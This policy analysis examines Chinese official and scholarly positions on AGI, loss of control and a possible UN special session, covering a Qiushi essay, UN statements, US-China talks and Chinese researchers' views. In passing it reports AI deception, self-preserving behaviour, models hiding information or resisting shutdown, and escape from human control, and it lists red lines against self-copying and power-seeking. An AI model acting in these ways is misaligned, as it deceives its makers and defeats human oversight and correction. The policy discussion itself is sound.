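The starkest warning so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, under the name Qing Yuan, which is probably a pen name. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) lists risks that cross borders too quickly for any one country to handle. The list begins with deepfakes and biased algorithms, followed by AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and then autonomous weapons and military command systems that shorten the time for decisions.

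Qing Yuan discusses frontier models last, and sees signs that they are already escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. In English, the term usually refers to AI systems improving themselves at an ever faster rate. The essay does not use the words AGI or superintelligence, but the danger it describes is close to the one Western researchers associate with them.

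Qing Yuan gives the warning only one sentence in a long essay, but introduces it as more alarming than what came before, so it seems to be placed at the end for emphasis. The essay contains no separate argument about it. Qing Yuan concludes from deepfakes, weapons and runaway AI alike that countries must cooperate.

The remedies are also general. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines that nobody may cross and repeats Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but does not specify where the lines would lie, who would draw them or how anyone would check compliance. The same passage defends each sovereign state's right to choose a governance model that suits its conditions, and rejects a single regulatory template. The two demands are compatible if the red lines are a minimum that all states share, and each state is free to set its own rules beyond it. They would conflict once the minimum needed enforcing.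 For example, a ban on models that can copy themselves to outside servers would work only if every country with such models tested for that ability in much the same way.

Qing Yuan then proposes starting with the easy problems, because rival blocs make full agreement unlikely soon. Countries should first work together in less sensitive fields such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust through projects with visible results. This is a reasonable way to get governments talking, but it leaves loss of control, the most alarming risk on the list, until late. The essay proposes long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection, but doesn't name loss of control as a topic for it.

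Qing Yuan calls the UN framework the most authoritative and representative one, but openly admits that it struggles to coordinate governance worldwide, and vaguely blames several complex factors. Qing Yuan also criticizes unnamed countries for bypassing the UN with exclusive clubs, although China founded WAICO outside the UN as well. The essay calls for the UN, WAICO and other multilateral platforms to all play an important role, but doesn't propose a UN process on the threat to human survival.

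Observers disagree about whether the essay signals policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post gives the opposing view, that this may be the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing down. The meaning of the key term is also open to dispute, since some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

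On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published a follow-up that repeats the essay's remedies almost word for word but omits the sentence on human survival. The omission is weak evidence of a retreat, because the follow-up drops the whole diagnosis, including deepfakes and weapons, and links to the full essay. *Qiushi*'s editors are unlikely to have printed the original sentence by accident, and its appearance probably means that officials can now discuss the danger openly. For now, that seems to fall short of a change of policy, which would need something more, such as a proposal for dealing with the danger.

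### Statements at the United Nations

China's most direct statement at the UN about loss of control was also one of its earliest. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, Zhang Jun set out five principles, the second of which was safety and controllability. He said countries should prevent risks beyond human control and make sure people could stop an AI system at critical moments. He also wanted the UN to coordinate work on guiding principles for AI in general. His remark about stopping a system was more concrete than anything in the Initiative, which came three months later.

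By June 2026, when the General Assembly questioned the two co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, China was emphasizing capacity-building instead. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, the Chinese delegate supported a leading role for the UN in AI governance and warned against an AI "Iron curtain". The delegate wanted cooperation on capacity-building to be "a core agenda item", which probably meant giving it priority rather than a numbered heading. The delegate also wanted more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology.

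China also asked the panel for practical recommendations, although Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs it, had said earlier in the meeting that it would not make any. The delegate did not mention AGI or loss of control. Each country had only three minutes, which helps explain the omission. But Russia, with the same limit, asked how to ensure human oversight when models help to create their successors, and Algeria noted that many experts fear systems that are too powerful and autonomous, so China could have raised the subject without standing out.

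China's pitch for its open-source models at the Global Dialogue in July was similar. In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reports.

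In these statements, Chinese diplomats do not propose, support or oppose an agenda item or special session on AGI, though outside experts have called for a special session. The statements are only a small part of what Chinese diplomats have said at the UN, and governments do much of their bargaining over agendas in private, so it is unclear whether any Chinese delegation has ever taken a position on the idea.

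### Talks with Washington

Chinese leaders have been more willing to discuss AI risk in separate talks with the United States. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, the two agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. American media reported three AI topics for that summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list, according to The Wire China. If the list is accurate, unexpected behaviour by AI systems is closer to loss of control than anything China raised in the Assembly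 a month later.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. The remark was one sentence, placed after trade, drugs, migration and telecom fraud and just before Taiwan. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions.

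The content of the guardrails remains unclear, and jacquesthibs points out that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them. The plan could cover AI. But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and any guardrail that touched on computing power would raise those disputes.

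A bilateral route makes some sense because Chinese and American companies build nearly all of the most capable models, but the other 191 UN members would have to wait for the result. Miailhe wants the two governments to agree on a common minimum for loss of control and malicious use, starting with ways to detect and respond to accidents, and then bring in other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union followed a similar order with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, settling most of it between themselves before the General Assembly endorsed it in 1968.

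## What Chinese scholars say about a separate UN process for AGI

The experts who asked the UN for a special session on AGI included one Chinese scholar, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their report makes the clearest case so far for treating AGI separately. Other Chinese researchers share some of these experts' fears but mostly want different things from the UN.

### The 2025 expert report

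The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), an association of former Assembly presidents, decided in 2024 to convene a panel on AGI. The panel's nine members released their report on 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The report had already gone to the President of the General Assembly by then. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, an American think tank, chaired the panel, which included Yoshua Bengio. The council cannot commit the UN or any government, although NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributes the panel's warning to the UN.

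The Council had partly decided in advance to treat AGI separately. It told the panel to concentrate on AGI and leave aside today's narrower systems, because earlier efforts, including the two Assembly resolutions of 2024, had focused on those. The panel's reasons for wanting a session on AGI therefore matter more than the recommendation itself, which was to be expected.

Most risks from existing AI come from people misusing it, the panel says, whereas AGI could form and carry out a catastrophic plan by itself, and people might not recognize the threat and respond in time. The panel adds that advanced models already show deceptive and self-preserving behaviour, and that if a later system escaped control, there might be no way to regain control.

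The panel then argues that national rules are not enough, because AGI built in one country could harm people everywhere. It favors working through the General Assembly. The panel thinks the UN is the best place to reach scientific and political agreement on the risks, coordinate policy and respond to emergencies, because every country has a seat there.

The last part of the argument is about time. dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a blog post that reproduces much of the report, quotes the panel's view that many forms of AGI could appear before 2030, while governance systems take years to build. Meanwhile, competing states and companies put speed ahead of safety. The argument depends heavily on the date, so the Korean translation, UNCPGA's *인공 일반 지능(AGI)으로의 전환 거버넌스* (2025), undermines it by putting AGI's arrival in "this century". The Spanish translation, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza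 de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), correctly has "this decade".

The panel wants a special session to consider four measures:

- a global observatory to track AGI research and give governments early warnings;
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI;
- a framework convention with tiers of risk, and measures ranging from standards and licensing to joint research facilities and red lines;
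- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, with the IAEA as a rough model.

Certification is the least developed of these. Under that heading, the panel only repeats a general paragraph on the need for governance, which looks like an editing mistake. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn (2025) writes that certifiers would verify that an AGI shares human values, stays under control and does not deceive people, though probably no one can currently verify all of this.

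The argument for the Assembly seems weaker than the argument about time. A special session can only make recommendations, and it would have no direct authority over the leading American and Chinese AI companies. The Assembly could start negotiations on a convention, but the convention would bind only the states that ratified it.

The proposal has moved slowly. According to *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025), Glenn and the Council were arranging to brief UN members in September 2025, and they discussed AGI over dinner with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) describes an open letter, issued through the Club of Rome, an international think tank, that also called for the session. But Glenn's May 2026 slides for the Council, *Artificial General Intelligence*, still listed a request by member states as a point for discussion, although a single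 government could start the procedure.

### Xue Lan

The panel's appendix confirms that Xue was a member. He is dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua, and directs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xue Lan* (2026). The publisher KeAi's profile, *Lan Xue*, adds that he is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. His UN roles include a seat on the UN committee of experts on public administration, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue*.

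These posts bring Xue close to the government, but they do not make the report Chinese policy. The Council called the panel independent, and the appendix lists his official posts as credentials without presenting him as China's representative. His membership is better evidence of his own view than of China's policy. The panel made its recommendations jointly and wrote that all its members thought AGI could well arrive this decade, so Xue presumably agreed with the recommendations and the forecast, or at least found them acceptable. His membership doesn't show how strongly he favours a special session, and neither does his endorsement of Glenn's book on AGI governance. South Asia Foresight Network's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* quotes the endorsement, in which he praises the book's clarity but not its proposals.

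Xue gave his own views in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In the translation by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on China, he divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He feared that AI would reach a cycle of improving itself without human engineers, which he said "must be avoided". When asked whether a pause could work, he described this danger but did not answer the question.

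Xue's views on institutions were more conventional. He values the UN for its legitimacy and its power to bring countries together, and sees WAICO as a complement that turns ideas into action. He did not mention a special session on AGI, but the interviewer asked mainly about Xi's approach and China's responsibilities, so the omission is only weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

### Zeng Yi and the appeals of 2025

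Zeng Yi has warned international bodies about extreme risks since at least July 2023, when he briefed the Security Council at its first debate on AI. He said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He also suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, which would have been a dedicated body for AI in general rather than for AGI.

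Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published his exchange with one of its commentators on why superintelligence worries the world. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gives excerpts in English. Zeng argues that a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that training on human feedback, today's main method of instilling values, will probably fail for a superintelligence. He would rather slow down than risk an irreversible outcome.

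He wants an "efficient and effective international institution" to coordinate AI governance and safety, and says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. But he would build on what exists, with governments deepening the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and promoting China's Initiative. In the excerpts, he does not ask for a special session or a new treaty.

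Zeng also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence differently than the expert panel does. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human level, and superintelligence as something like a living being that may develop its own goals. By that definition, delegates at a session on AGI could spend much of their time on the less dangerous technology. The difference is partly about vocabulary, since the panel also fears systems that escape human control, but diplomats would have to settle it before agreeing on a title for the session.

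Two international appeals in the autumn of 2025 made firmer demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September, asks governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline they now look very unlikely to meet. The Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 130,000 signatures by February 2026.

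The best-known Chinese signatories of the superintelligence statement are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. It is less clear which Chinese researchers signed the red-lines call. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng had all backed red lines earlier, in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, deceiving their makers, or helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. This is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists see extreme risks as a distinct problem. It is weaker evidence of support for a UN process, because a government could support all these limits and still prefer to negotiate them elsewhere.

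### Scholars who begin elsewhere

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), by a Fudan University team led by Yao Xu, begins with inequality between countries. It presents development and security as equally important, and warns that poorer countries may be stuck supplying data and following other countries' rules. It also discusses loss of control during a transition to AGI, and calls for governments to set non-negotiable red lines on matters of human survival and strategic stability. Countries could regulate privacy and employment in their own ways. The UN would be the main channel for all of this, working through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, so extreme risks would get stricter rules without a separate process.

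One reason Yao gives for caution about AGI in particular is that nobody agrees on how to define it, so governments cannot tell whether it has arrived. They may act too late if they wait for certainty, or restrict useful technology needlessly if they act early. For example, Glenn notes in his 2026 slides that some people think AGI already exists by one definition, although the Council had asked for a report on something still to come. This difficulty need not stop the UN, which has worked on terrorism for decades without an agreed definition of it. Governments could also name abilities instead of using the word AGI, as the scientists in Beijing did.

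The second Fudan team, led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, goes furthest in separating superintelligence from other AI. Yang and colleagues think superintelligence would change the structure of human existence, and they reject the idea that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. They propose an ethical "contract" between people and machines, under which software would monitor friction between the two, suspend any conflict and pass it to people to decide. They hope this will provide a theoretical basis for carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact, and do not appear to want a new UN forum for superintelligence.

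*Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026) puts practical cooperation first. Jia Zifang teaches at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong at Peking University. They would start with technical safety standards, as the minimum that states can agree on, and cite civil aviation as a field where common rules coexist with national differences. Their examples of such standards are a ban on AI making wartime decisions independently and common labels for AI-generated images. They consider help for developing countries equally important, and want to govern innovation without slowing it. They do not discuss AGI or superintelligence, but their method could still help, since countries that had learned to test ordinary systems together would find it easier to test dangerous ones.

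Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has superintelligence in mind. He compares three approaches to governing AI: strict law in the European Union, flexible and largely voluntary rules in the United States, and China's mix of basic laws and adaptable mechanisms. He thinks none is sufficient alone. According to *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), published by the United Nations University, Ji doubts that civilizations can agree on one set of ethics for AI. He would rather make systems predictable, auditable and controllable everywhere, with international organizations harmonizing standards and certification.

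Ji expects this to take a long time, as legal systems did after the Industrial Revolution. But Xue says that societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology, and that one can now arrive "like a tsunami". The slow process Ji expects would end too late if the expert panel is right about AGI arriving this decade. Going slowly makes more sense if AGI takes much longer, since a convention negotiated in haste might regulate the wrong thing.

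These scholars differ in how independent they are of the state. Ji and Wang write as university professors. Xue is an academic with official advisory posts. Zeng works at a state academy and contributed, alongside state-linked bodies, to the World Internet Conference's report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Jia's university belongs to the Foreign Ministry. Zhou Li (2026) is probably the retired diplomat and former deputy head of the Party's International Department. He presents capacity-building as a shared duty and controllability as the bottom line, and mentions experiments in which models hid information or resisted being shut down. Scholars at Chinese public institutions have good reason to praise official policy, so their support for the Initiative is weaker evidence of their own views than the points on which they go beyond it.

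### Neglected risks and poorer countries

The best evidence for a separate AGI process comes from the UN's Scientific Panel, which covers AI in general. In comments quoted in Glenn's slides, Bengio regrets that the panel has no working group on AGI, though one group covers misalignment and related safety problems. He says most members worry much more about current harms, inequality and the Global South, and he expected them to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that could follow.

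In its preliminary report in July, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that many of AI's harms fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged (UN News, 2026). One process can therefore describe both problems. Acting on them is harder, because the panel makes no recommendations and governments use the Global Dialogue mainly for discussion.

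Opponents of a separate process can reply that diplomats have limited time. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken part in no influential process on AI governance. Many of them have small missions in New York, and months of talks on AGI would leave their diplomats less time to discuss computing power or training. Yet Yao's own account suggests that safety is currently the topic getting less attention, as Western governments and recent AI summits turn towards investment and development. A special session would also give all 118 countries a seat, unlike talks between Washington and Beijing.

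The worry about favouring frontier states applies more to what might follow a session than to the session itself. Certification needs laboratories and expert testers, which only a few countries have. Those countries could end up deciding who else may build advanced AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while asking the others to forgo them. The 2025 panel lists the concentration of AGI in a few hands among its six main risks and wants a convention to share the benefits fairly, but it does not explain how poorer countries would get a real say over the tests.

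A working group on AGI within the Scientific Panel, which Glenn also wants, would need fewer resources as a first step than a separate UN process. It would give the subject regular attention and take little away from development work. The group could tell governments how close the danger is, but they would still have to negotiate any limits among themselves. The two Chinese candidates for the panel were Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*).
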